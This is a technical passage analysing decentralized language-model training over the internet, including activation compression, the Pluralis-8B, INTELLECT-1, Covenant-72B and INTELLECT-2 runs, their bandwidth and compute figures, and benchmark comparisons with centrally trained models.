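The rule doesn't count the memory needed for activations, so the real limits are lower. An operator can raise them by moving the precise copy and the running averages to the server's ordinary memory. This leaves about 4 bytes per parameter on the chips and raises the eight-chip limit to somewhere below 160 billion parameters, but the server must then copy data back and forth at every update. Training with fewer bits per number would also save memory. Even with these methods, a frontier-sized model doesn't fit on one gaming card.

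A site with several servers and a fast internal network can split a replica of the model across those servers and use DiLoCo or SparseLoCo to synchronize with other sites. *DiLoCoX* (2025), for example, describes a framework that can pre-train a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gbps network. At 16 bytes per parameter, one replica of that model needs at least 22 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

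People with one or two chips each have to split the model across the internet. The usual way to split very large models won't work there because it divides individual layers, so all the machines holding parts of a layer have to exchange data whenever the model uses it. According to *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), this exchange is the main reason that data centers need links approaching a terabyte per second. Pipeline parallelism requires less communication because each machine holds whole layers and only passes its results to the next one.

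### What crosses the boundary between two machines

For each token, a machine passes forward a list of activations whose length is the model's width. It gets back a list of gradients of the same length.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give figures for a model of 8.6 billion parameters with a width of 5,120. One sequence of 4,096 tokens produces

$$4096 \times 5120 \times 32 \text{ bits} \approx 671 \text{ megabits}$$

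at every boundary. This takes 3.4 seconds over a 200 Mbps link, while a typical machine in their run needed less than 0.3 seconds to do its share of the computation.

Unlike in DiLoCo, the machines can't save these results up for 500 steps, because the next machine can't proceed until they arrive. Over the 500 billion tokens of that run, each boundary would have carried about 10 petabytes in each direction. A DiLoCo replica of the same size, exchanging 32-bit values every 500 steps, would send about 4 terabytes over the whole run. The boundary traffic is about 2,500 times as large, although a group of machines can share it.

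Pipelines need less bandwidth relative to their computation as models get wider, an effect that Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) call the square-cube law in *SWARM Parallelism*. In their simplified model, each pipeline stage multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations, and then sends on n² numbers, so computation grows faster than data as n increases. In a language model with a fixed number of tokens, doubling the width roughly quadruples the work per layer but only doubles the activations. A chip of the same speed then has four times as long to send twice as much data, so it needs about half the bandwidth to keep busy.

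The law compares computation with communication on the same chip. A chip that is ten times faster finishes its stage in a tenth of the time, so it needs ten times the bandwidth. Wider layers also use more memory, so at some point the model needs more stages, which adds more boundaries between them.

Ryabinin and colleagues built on the law to design SWARM, a system that can train across unreliable machines. Several machines hold copies of each stage, and software routes every batch through whichever ones are available, giving more work to the faster ones. Machines can also move to a stage that has become a bottleneck. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on low-power chips with less than 200 Mbps of bandwidth. The model reused its layers and would otherwise have had about 13 billion parameters. They sent values in 8 bits, which is far too little compression for a modern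 chip on a home connection.

### Compressing activations

Activations are harder to compress than pseudo-gradients. SparseLoCo can send a value it left out in a later message, because the parameter it belongs to is still there. Activations belong to one particular piece of text, so values left out of one batch can't be sent with the next. Errors also pass through all the remaining layers and can grow on the way. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) tested three standard methods, including keeping only the largest values, on an eight-layer model. None could train it at anything near 100-fold compression.

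Ramasinghe and colleagues at Pluralis Research, which trains models across the internet, developed a method called Protocol Models. It changes the model so that its activations take less data to send.

A language model keeps a running list of d numbers for each token, and each layer adds something to it. If X⁰ holds the starting lists for all tokens, then after l layers

$$X^{l} = X^{0} + \sum_{i=1}^{l}\left(A^{i} W_{1}^{i} + B^{i} W_{2}^{i}\right)$$

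where A and B are intermediate results inside layer i, and W₁ and W₂ are the matrices that turn them into additions to the list. Normally these additions can point in any of d directions. Protocol Models force all the W matrices to produce additions in the same k directions, with k much smaller than d.

For instance, suppose that lists have three numbers and every layer may only add multiples of (1, 2, 2). If the layers so far have added (3, 6, 6) in total, the sender only has to transmit the number 3. In general, every machine holds a matrix U that defines the k allowed directions, and the sender transmits C:

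$$C = \left(X^{l} - X_{\text{fixed}}\right)U, \qquad X^{l} = C\,U^{\top} + X_{\text{fixed}}$$

X_fixed is the part of the starting embeddings that training never changes. It depends only on the tokens and their positions, so the receiver can look it up. The part that training does change must also stay within the k allowed directions. The gradients sent back can be compressed the same way. With a width of 4,096 and k = 40, the traffic shrinks about 100-fold.

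In their largest test, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 Nvidia L4 chips, a fairly slow type. They put each of the model's 32 layers in a separate stage and spread the stages over four cloud regions in North America, Europe and Asia, so that no two neighboring stages were in the same region. Links between regions ran at 60 to 350 Mbps. With compression, training was as fast as in a single region with links of at least 16 Gbps. Without compression, the scattered version was 13 times slower.

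### The quality cost of fewer directions

Ramasinghe and colleagues call the compression lossless, and the receiver does get back exactly what the sender had. But the sender's model is more restricted than an ordinary one, so it could learn less well. They argue that it shouldn't, because the matrices in ordinary models also drift toward a small number of directions when trained with AdamW. After 12 billion tokens, a restricted 640-million-parameter model had a slightly better perplexity than an unrestricted one, 12.53 compared with 12.61.

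*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. It combines the Pluralis method with SparseLoCo, so that a group of small participants forms one replica and the replicas synchronize every 50 steps. The table shows the loss of a 512-million-parameter model split into four stages. In the last column, half the replicas are at well-connected sites and don't compress their activations.

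| Activation traffic | All replicas compressed | Increase | Half compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2.73 | | 2.73 |
| 8 times smaller | 2.84 | 3.8% | 2.82 |
| 24 times smaller | 2.89 | 5.8% | 2.88 |
| 96 times smaller | 2.96 | 8.1% | 2.94 |
| 768 times smaller | 3.07 | 12.4% | 3.00 |

SparseLoCo isn't the only cause of the drop in quality, since 8-fold compression still raised the loss by 2.2% in ordinary data parallelism with AdamW. The model's small width can't be the whole explanation either. At 8-fold compression, the model keeps 192 directions, far more than the 40 that Ramasinghe and colleagues used, and it still loses quality.

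Obeidi and colleagues left out some parts of the original method, but restoring them didn't help. Slowly adjusting the allowed directions during training made no difference, and forcing the matrices back into those directions after every update raised the loss from 2.84 to 2.88. Better settings reduced the loss at 8-fold compression from 2.84 to 2.82. Several of the researchers work at Covenant AI, which has a competing approach, and the favorable results come from Pluralis, so settling this would take an independent comparison at several billion parameters. In the one larger test that Obeidi and colleagues ran, at 1 billion parameters, 8-fold compression raised the loss by a discouraging 5.9%, though with different training settings.

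Making up for these increases in loss can take much more compute. By the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted for DiLoCo, offsetting a 3.8% higher loss takes about twice the compute, and offsetting 8.1% takes nearly five times. The formula may not apply here, and Obeidi and colleagues closed roughly half the gap to the uncompressed model with only 20% more training data, which lowered the loss at 8-fold compression to 2.78. Using extra compute can still be worthwhile if the chips would otherwise sit idle waiting for data.

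Another company, Macrocosmos AI, claims 128-fold compression without a significant slowdown in learning. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which small extra layers on either side of a boundary learn to shorten the activations and expand them again. Aboudib and colleagues also found that models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer that learned faster than AdamW in their tests, use more directions, which makes them harder to compress. Switching to Muon to speed up learning may therefore require sending more data.

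### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis tested its methods in a public training run between May 14 and June 23, 2026. Avraham and colleagues describe the resulting model, Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. The training system, Agora, routes work much as SWARM does. Outside contributors supplied 330 machines over the 40 days, most with consumer graphics cards, but Pluralis admitted only about 60 at a time.

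The model had seven stages. Each of the five middle stages ran on four Pluralis machines and roughly a dozen from contributors. The first and last stages ran only on Pluralis machines, and those two stages' machines alone supplied 30% of the run's computing power. No contributor held more than one stage, so only Pluralis, which had machines in every stage, had the full model. Avraham and colleagues themselves say that the run was not decentralized.

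Activations were about 100 times smaller than normal. Machines that shared a stage also had to keep their copies of its parameters similar. In Node0, an earlier Pluralis run, these machines exchanged compressed gradients at every step, and waiting for the exchanges became the main bottleneck. This time, each machine updated its own copy and averaged 5% of the parameters with the others every 20 steps, in the background, so covering all the parameters took 400 steps. This is close to local SGD, except that the exchange is spread over many steps and there is no outer optimizer.

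The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of theoretical chip speed, that is 63% of what a Llama model of similar size achieves on a cluster of H100 chips. Machines in the middle stages typically spent 0.14 seconds waiting for data for every 0.28 seconds of computing. Bandwidth above the required 200 Mbps did not affect how much work a contributor got done. Delay did seem to matter, as the contributors with the slowest response times, up to 80 milliseconds, processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the fastest. Some of that gap came from differences in chips, since many of the best-connected machines also had data-center cards.

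The 63% figure measures only speed. The final training loss was 2.41. Avraham and colleagues compared the loss with that of a centralized run for the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps, and the centralized run did slightly better. That run used the same compressed activations and partial averaging, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines and connections did little harm, but not how much better an ordinary model would have been. A test with a 1-billion-parameter model found no difference from a centralized reference over about 10,000 steps, although it is unclear from the description whether that reference was also compressed.

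Pluralis-8B took 3 × 10²² FLOP, about one sixteen-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. A much larger run would need more machines per stage or more stages. Adding stages lowers the replica penalty because more machines share each copy of the model. With 10,000 machines, splitting each model across 100 of them reduces the number of replicas from 10,000 to 100. By the rough extrapolation from Epoch AI's figures, this would lower the penalty from a factor of 6 to about 2.5. But each batch would then have to cross 99 slow links in each direction, compared with six in Pluralis-8B, and the delays add up.

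Adding machines to a stage means there are more copies to keep in sync. The last stage of Pluralis-8B was the slowest and held up all the others. Pluralis decided against giving it more machines because it expected the extra copies to slow down learning by more than they sped up the computation.

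## Training runs carried out over the internet

Pluralis-8B was trained mostly on consumer graphics cards, but the larger training runs over the internet have used data-center servers, each with enough memory to hold a full copy of the model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in late 2024. Nous Research, another startup, followed with Consilience 40B on its Psyche network, and Covenant AI began training Covenant-72B in September 2025.

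*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of these runs. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the last and gives some data on Consilience.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72.7 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Total FLOP | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ |
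| Participants at one time | up to 14 servers | – | up to 20 per round |
| Participants overall | 30 | – | at least 70 |
| Chips per participant | 8 H100s | – | 8 B200s or more |
| H | 100 | 1 | 30 |
| Bandwidth | 500 Mbps to 4 Gbps | – | 500 Mbps down, 110 Mbps up (doubtful, see below) |
| Share of time spent computing | 83 to 96% | – | 94.5% |
| Who could join | approved contributors | approved contributors | anyone |

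The FLOP totals come from the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For Covenant-72B, 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

Covenant-72B seems to be the largest model pre-trained over the internet as of early December 2026. In May 2026, the network behind it, since renamed Teutonic, publicly committed to training a trillion-parameter model, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The model Teutonic released in August has 8.6 billion parameters.

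### INTELLECT-1

The run lasted 42 days, from October 10 to November 22, 2024. It started with 4 servers and grew to as many as 14, in up to eight data centers on three continents. The contributors included companies such as Hugging Face as well as people known only by their online handles.

Each server held one replica, divided among its eight chips. The servers used DiLoCo with an H of 100 steps, which Jaghouar and colleagues call conservative. Those steps took about 38 minutes.

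The software sent each value of a pseudo-gradient in 8 bits instead of 32. It divided the range within six standard deviations of the mean into 256 bins and sent each value's bin number. As in Streaming DiLoCo, the servers added up the values in 32 bits to avoid losing precision. Sending a quarter as much data, a hundredth as often, cuts traffic 400-fold compared with exchanging 32-bit gradients at every step.

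The servers formed a ring in which each one sent data only to the next. This spreads the load evenly, but the slowest link limits the speed of the whole ring, and fast links sometimes became slow for no apparent reason. A background program therefore kept measuring the speeds between servers and looked for the order that made the slowest link as fast as possible. All the traffic went through a virtual private network, which itself became a bottleneck, especially between continents.

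Published figures for the length of each exchange disagree. Epoch AI gives 7 minutes and Lidin and colleagues give 8.3, while the text of the technical report has both "1 to 7 minutes" and 10 minutes. The measurements in the same report are the best guide:

| Location of servers | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
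| Three continents | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

The worldwide exchange took a median of 7.8 minutes, which fits the computing share of 83%, since 38 / (38 + 7.8) is 0.83. The 8.3 minutes may be a mean, which would be higher because some exchanges took up to twice as long as the median. The bandwidth also fits, since each server in a ring of 14 has to send about 150 gigabits per exchange, which requires an average of about 320 Mbps over 469 seconds. Jaghouar and colleagues also write that communication took 2 to 10% of the training time, but by their measurements that is true only within the United States, and the worldwide share was 17%.

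The computing share also counts only the exchanges as delays. The run had about 93,000 steps, judging by when its last phase began. At 38 minutes per 100 steps, those would take only about 25 of the 42 days, and the exchanges would add one to five days. Adding servers took up some of the remaining time, because the others stopped and waited 30 to 60 minutes while a new one downloaded the model. The team also went back to a saved copy after losing several servers at once.

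INTELLECT-1 was mediocre for its time. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing gets 25%. Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which were trained on the same number of tokens in 2023, scored 35.1% and 46.9%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the internet links, because the training data differed. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1's overall capability close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centralized model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute, so training over the internet can't have made the model drastically worse.

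### Consilience 40B

Consilience used about five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues ran on both models. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, which is no better than random guessing.

Nous Research trained it with DeMo, which did worse than data parallelism in the experiments by Sarfi and colleagues. The optimizer may therefore be part of the problem, but the choice of training data could matter as much. Nous Research says in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run verified that it could train a model of this size over internet bandwidth, and that it would now move "from provability to performance." That seems fair, since the run is evidence that the network functioned but hardly any evidence that it could produce a good model.

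Nous Research next planned to use Psyche to refine a 36-billion-parameter model that ByteDance had pre-trained. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a later refinement run that averaged 144,000 tokens per second across 24 participants. Prime Intellect has also built on other companies' pre-training. For *INTELLECT-3* (2025), it refined an existing 106-billion-parameter model on up to 512 H200 chips, in what Epoch AI describes as a centralized setting.

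### How Covenant-72B worked

Covenant AI wanted to train a larger model without approving the contributors first. Anyone could join, but a participant needed at least eight B200 chips or the equivalent to be competitive, according to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*. Each participant, or peer, held one replica, and a round went as follows:

1. Every peer took 30 inner steps on its assigned data, in a window of 20 minutes.
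2. It compressed its pseudo-gradient about 146-fold with SparseLoCo and uploaded the result to a cloud storage service.
3. A validator, which scored the submissions, selected at most 20 of them.
4. All peers downloaded the selected files, averaged them and updated their replicas.

Before averaging the submissions, the software rescaled each one relative to the median size so that no peer could dominate the result with an unusually large update.

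A replica of this size barely fits on one server. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, it needs about 1.16 terabytes of memory, and eight B200s have about 1.44. SparseLoCo's stored remainder takes up to another 0.3 terabytes, and the activations need room as well. Lidin and colleagues therefore kept the remainder in the server's ordinary memory during the inner steps. To compress the update, the software moved the remainder onto the chips and moved AdamW's running averages off.

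On average, 24.4 peers submitted an update in each round, and 16.9 of those updates were applied to the model. Covenant AI kept more peers active than it could use so that a replacement was ready when one dropped out. As a result, nearly a third of the submitted updates went unused.

Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the whole run, based on IDs on a blockchain. They treat the number as a minimum because an ID can pass to a new owner. But one owner can also hold several IDs, so there could be fewer than 70 independent parties.

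Fewer peers took part than the organizers had planned for, so reaching the target number of tokens took more steps. To lengthen the schedule, they held the inner learning rate constant for 13,500 steps. Later the loss stopped improving, and lowering the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped.

Even the number of tokens is an estimate, because peers send only pseudo-gradients and can change their own code to process data faster. The planned amount of work gives a rough check. Each peer was supposed to process 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. With 30 steps per round, 16.9 peers and about 6,190 rounds, that makes

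$$192 \times 2048 \times 30 \times 16.9 \times 6190 \approx 1.23 \times 10^{12}$$

tokens, somewhat more than the reported 1.1 trillion. Covenant AI corrects its estimates for failed uploads, which may account for the difference.

Those rounds would take 91 days without interruptions, at 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication each. The run began on September 12, 2025, and Epoch AI still described it as under way 108 days later, on December 29. As with INTELLECT-1, some of the time must have gone to something other than rounds.

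The high computing share is also little guide to how much of the chips' speed was used. The 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP over 91 days averages about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or about 20% of the theoretical 16-bit speed of the servers whose work counted, compared with 36 to 41% for INTELLECT-1. The average is also far below the 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second that Epoch AI gave for the network in December 2025, which is roughly the theoretical 8-bit speed of 25 such servers.

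### The 70-second exchange

According to Lidin and colleagues, an exchange took 70 seconds on average, over a connection that never exceeded 500 Mbps for downloads or 110 Mbps for uploads. These numbers don't fit together. At 0.219 bits per parameter, one compressed pseudo-gradient is

$$72.7 \times 10^{9} \times 0.219 \text{ bits} \approx 15.9 \text{ gigabits} \approx 2 \text{ gigabytes}$$

and with 20 peers, each one has to send its own file and fetch 19 others:

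$$\frac{15.9 \text{ Gb}}{110 \text{ Mbps}} \approx 145 \text{ s}, \qquad \frac{19 \times 15.9 \text{ Gb}}{500 \text{ Mbps}} \approx 605 \text{ s}$$

The upload alone would take twice as long as the whole exchange supposedly did. Together, the two transfers would take 12.5 minutes.

Neither the cloud storage nor better compression explains the gap. The cloud storage saves a peer from uploading its file 19 times, but the peer still has to download every other peer's file. Even with the best possible encoding of the values' positions, a file would be 1.3 gigabytes and the exchange would take more than eight minutes.

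The most likely explanation is that someone confused megabits with megabytes, which are eight times as large. At 500 megabytes per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, the transfers would take about 94 seconds with the files as described, or 63 seconds with the best possible encoding, and the reported 70 seconds falls between the two.

A smaller test also suggests that the speed limits are in megabytes, not megabits. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 12 seconds under the same two limits, for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 peers. The transfers would take about 8 seconds if the limits are in megabytes and about 65 seconds if they are in megabits. This is still a guess, and neither paper confirms it.

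Sarfi and colleagues explain that the 70 seconds come from a test with one monitored machine and a 70-billion-parameter model, not from a log of the run. But Covenant AI separately reported that communication took about 6% of the time during the run, which agrees well with 70 seconds in a 21-minute round. The duration is therefore probably about right, so the error is probably in the bandwidth figure.

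If the limits were in megabytes per second, the peers needed about 4 Gbps for downloads and nearly 1 Gbps for uploads. Those speeds are normal for a data center but rare in a home, so the unit affects who could take part. With the bandwidth as stated, the same peers would have spent only about 62% of their time computing, unless they had lengthened the window or overlapped the exchange with training.

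### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two centrally trained models of similar size: Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, and K2, a 65-billion-parameter open model from the LLM360 project. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent when tested without worked examples in the prompt.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
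| Total FLOP | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

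Covenant-72B beats K2 on three of the seven benchmarks and LLaMA-2-70B on two, and was trained with less compute than either. This is an advance over the earlier internet runs and shows that training over slow links does not necessarily ruin a model of this size.

The comparison doesn't show that the slow links didn't hurt the model's performance, because the three models were trained on different data with different recipes, and developers had become much better at selecting training data since LLaMA-2. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, and suggest that differences in data and recipes explain why their model does worse on some benchmarks. But those differences could equally explain why it does better on others.

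Covenant-72B scored 62.5% on MMLU before its last 14 billion tokens of training, behind both rivals. For those tokens, Covenant AI switched from web text to a mixture of instructions, code, mathematics and other selected material, and the score rose to 67.1%. Any developer can make the same switch in any data center. Sarfi and colleagues say that training a centralized copy on the same data would have been impractical because of the cost, so it remains unknown how much performance is lost by training over the internet at this scale.

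Covenant AI also fine-tuned the model into a chatbot, without using the network. The chatbot followed instructions better than the two rivals' chat versions and scored higher on competition mathematics. K2's chat version did better on grade-school word problems, scoring 79.0% to the chatbot's 63.9%, and both rivals did better on two sets of reasoning tasks.

By the standards of 2026, all three are old models. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that a model like Covenant-72B would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but might seem a bit old-fashioned in 2026. Teutonic's August model is a fairer comparison. It has less than an eighth as many parameters as Covenant-72B, but the page that accompanies it, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, reports that it does better on 10 of 11 benchmarks. It scores 75.3% on MMLU and 39.4% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 67.1% and 20.8% for Covenant-72B.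 The developers haven't documented its training data or whether that data included test questions, so the margin may be inflated.

Teutonic-I was also trained very differently, through a 70-day competition in which participants used their own data and hardware to improve the current best version of the model. Whenever a participant's model predicted text better by a clear enough margin, it became the new starting point for everyone. This happened in 203 of 2,163 contests. The method needs almost no bandwidth, because participants only have to download a finished model occasionally. But it doesn't combine the work of different participants, so losing attempts are wasted, and each participant has to be able to train the whole model alone.

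Open projects with access to conventional computing power are working at a larger scale. One of them, Marin, started training a model with 535 billion parameters in 2026, using computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token, and its training on 18 trillion tokens was due to finish on December 1, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). That training requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

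### Data-center servers on internet links

Nvidia rates its DGX B200, a server with eight B200 chips, at up to 14.3 kilowatts. If every peer in Covenant-72B had one such server, the 20 peers in a full round drew at most 286 kilowatts. At the same rating, the average of 24.4 active peers would draw about 350 kilowatts, or between 420 and 520 with cooling and other overheads. Actual power use may have been higher if some peers had more chips than the minimum, or lower because servers rarely draw their full rating.

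All the servers in the run would therefore fill two or three racks at the density of Microsoft's Atlanta site. Colossus 2 has about 3,600 times as much power for its computing equipment as those servers use. INTELLECT-1 was smaller, with 14 servers. Nvidia rates the equivalent H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, so 14 would draw about 143 kilowatts, roughly the power of one Atlanta rack.

Only the links between these servers ran over the internet. Inside each server, eight chips shared a replica of the model and communicated at every step over connections more than 10,000 times as fast as a 500 Mbps line. The run did not use the kind of network that joins thousands of servers in a large data center, but it still relied on fast connections between the chips in each server.

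A B200 server costs several hundred thousand dollars and can draw as much power as a dozen average American homes, so most peers probably owned or rented machines in commercial data centers rather than running them at home. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* describes Psyche as a way to use idle computing power in data centers around the world. For an earlier model with 15 billion parameters, Nous Research got hardware from Oracle, Lambda Labs, Northern Data and Crusoe, all cloud or data-center companies, according to VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model*.

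Training over the internet doesn't guarantee that the machines were far apart. Jaghouar and colleagues mapped the locations of INTELLECT-1's servers, but Covenant-72B's peers were identified by blockchain IDs, which don't show where a machine is, so two of them could have been in the same building.

The runs show that about 20 separately owned or rented servers can train a 72-billion-parameter model together without a shared site or private network. Each server needs a fast connection and about as much electricity as one or two ordinary data-center racks, which thousands of commercial facilities can supply. Training on home hardware is harder, and the best example is still Pluralis-8B, which used only about 5% as much compute as Covenant-72B.

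## Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Most of the runs described so far were for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the scores determine how the model is updated. This stage is easier to spread over distant machines because the machines that make the attempts don't need to communicate with one another.

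The tasks usually have answers that a program can check, such as math problems with a known result or code that has to pass tests. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, describe GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) as the dominant method for training models to reason. The model writes a group of G attempts at each problem. Attempt i earns a reward r_i, often 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and its advantage is

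$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to write the four correct attempts and less likely to write the other 12. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

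### Generating and updating

A model writes an attempt one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) explains that generation is therefore limited mainly by memory speed, whereas updates need fast arithmetic. Epoch AI points out that generating attempts takes more chip-hours than the backward pass, even though it needs fewer operations.

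The machines that generate attempts (generators) also need much less memory than machines that train the model. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes, compared with 512 gigabytes for a replica in training. One gaming card can't hold 64 gigabytes, but a few cards in one machine can.

The machines that update the model, called the trainer, must send each new version to all the generators. If the generators waited for it, they would sit idle during every update and transfer. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep working with an older version. An attempt by a slightly outdated model still has a valid score, and the current model would probably have written something similar. This similarity decreases as the delay grows, so the method only tolerates a limited lag.

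### How INTELLECT-2 worked

Prime Intellect tested this over the internet in 2025. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe two weeks of training on top of QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had already been through reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated attempts. Each step went as follows:

1. The trainer, a cluster that Prime Intellect trusted, sent a new version of the model to relay servers in pieces. Generators started downloading before the relays had the whole file, and checked the result against a checksum from the trainer.
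2. Each generator asked a server which step still needed attempts. A formula based on its address, the step and its earlier submissions chose the problems, so contributors couldn't pick easy ones.
3. The generators uploaded their attempts, and validators checked a random sample of the files.
4. Once the trainer had 16 useful attempts at each of 256 problems, it used these 4,096 attempts for eight updates.

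The model's parameters took up 62 gigabytes, and sending them to all the generators took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbps. Collecting enough checked attempts took another 22 minutes in a first experiment with short answers and 29 minutes in the main run, which allowed longer ones. Each training step took 21 or 22 minutes. In the main run, it therefore took about 43 minutes to send out a new version of the model and collect a full batch from it. That is roughly the length of two training steps, which matches the two-step lag that Jaghouar and colleagues chose. They report that the trainer was rarely idle.

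Anyone could contribute a generator, so contributors could try to cheat, for example by running a smaller model to save money. To detect this, the software on each generator recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1%. A validator then ran the finished text through the correct model and compared the fingerprints. Checking the text this way is up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the validator can process all the tokens at once. Validators also looked for attempts that stopped suspiciously early and for tokens that the correct model would have been unlikely to choose. If a file failed these checks, the contributor paid a penalty and lost its place in the pool.

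The generators also computed the scores. Jaghouar and colleagues describe only one check on the scores, which is that the values fall within set bounds, so it's unclear what would have stopped a contributor from marking a wrong answer as correct.

### Four times as much generating as updating

Prime Intellect filtered the problems twice. Before the run, it used a smaller model to help remove problems that were too easy or too hard. In an earlier test, a 7-billion-parameter model barely improved when trained on unfiltered problems, but improved clearly when trained on those it could initially solve in one to four of eight attempts. During the run, the system discarded every group of attempts with identical rewards and collected more until the batch was full. This adds work for the machines generating attempts but not for the trainer.

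Jaghouar and colleagues measured generating as using about 4.5 times as much compute as updating, though they also give the ratio as roughly 4 to 1. They don't separate the effect of filtering from other causes. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so generating would need only a third as many operations as updating if the trainer used every attempt once. A ratio of 4.5 in operations performed would mean that the generators wrote more than 13 tokens for each one the trainer used. Filtering may have removed that many, but the figure may instead be based on the chips' theoretical speed, much of which goes unused during generation.

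Jaghouar and colleagues expect the ratio to rise because harder problems take more attempts per success. That would let a larger share of the work move to scattered machines.

### Did the model improve?

INTELLECT-2's rewards on its training problems rose during the run, but its benchmark results were less impressive. The table gives scores in percent.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
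| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

INTELLECT-2's gain over its base model, QwQ-32B, on AIME 2024 is less than one of the exam's 30 problems. Kryś and colleagues cite later work by Hochlehnert and colleagues for the criticism that INTELLECT-2 did not clearly improve on its base model. Jaghouar and colleagues themselves say that large gains were hard to get because QwQ-32B had already had so much reinforcement learning. That may be right, but a centralized run with the same recipe would have been a better test of whether the scattered machines limited the gains. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the system worked, but it does little to show that the system could make a model much better.

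### The return to one cluster

For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster, where it trained the model for two months, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. The announcement of *INTELLECT-3* gives no reason for this choice, but it does explain why the company kept the asynchronous method. When a model works on long tasks with many actions, some attempts take far longer than others, and waiting for the slowest would hold up every step.

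Bandwidth may have been one reason. At 16 bits each, INTELLECT-3's 106 billion parameters come to 212 gigabytes, which would take about 48 minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's 590 Mbps. According to the technical report on *INTELLECT-3*, the generators paused mid-attempt to load each new version of the model and then continued, so several versions could contribute to one attempt. The system discarded attempts that spanned too many versions. Replacing the model this often is easy inside a cluster but impractical if each transfer takes most of an hour.

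### Sending only the parameters that changed

Research from 2026 largely removes the bandwidth problem. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the generators' parameters stay exactly the same from one update to the next. The trainer stores parameters in 32 bits, but the generators use 16-bit copies, which are too coarse to register most updates.

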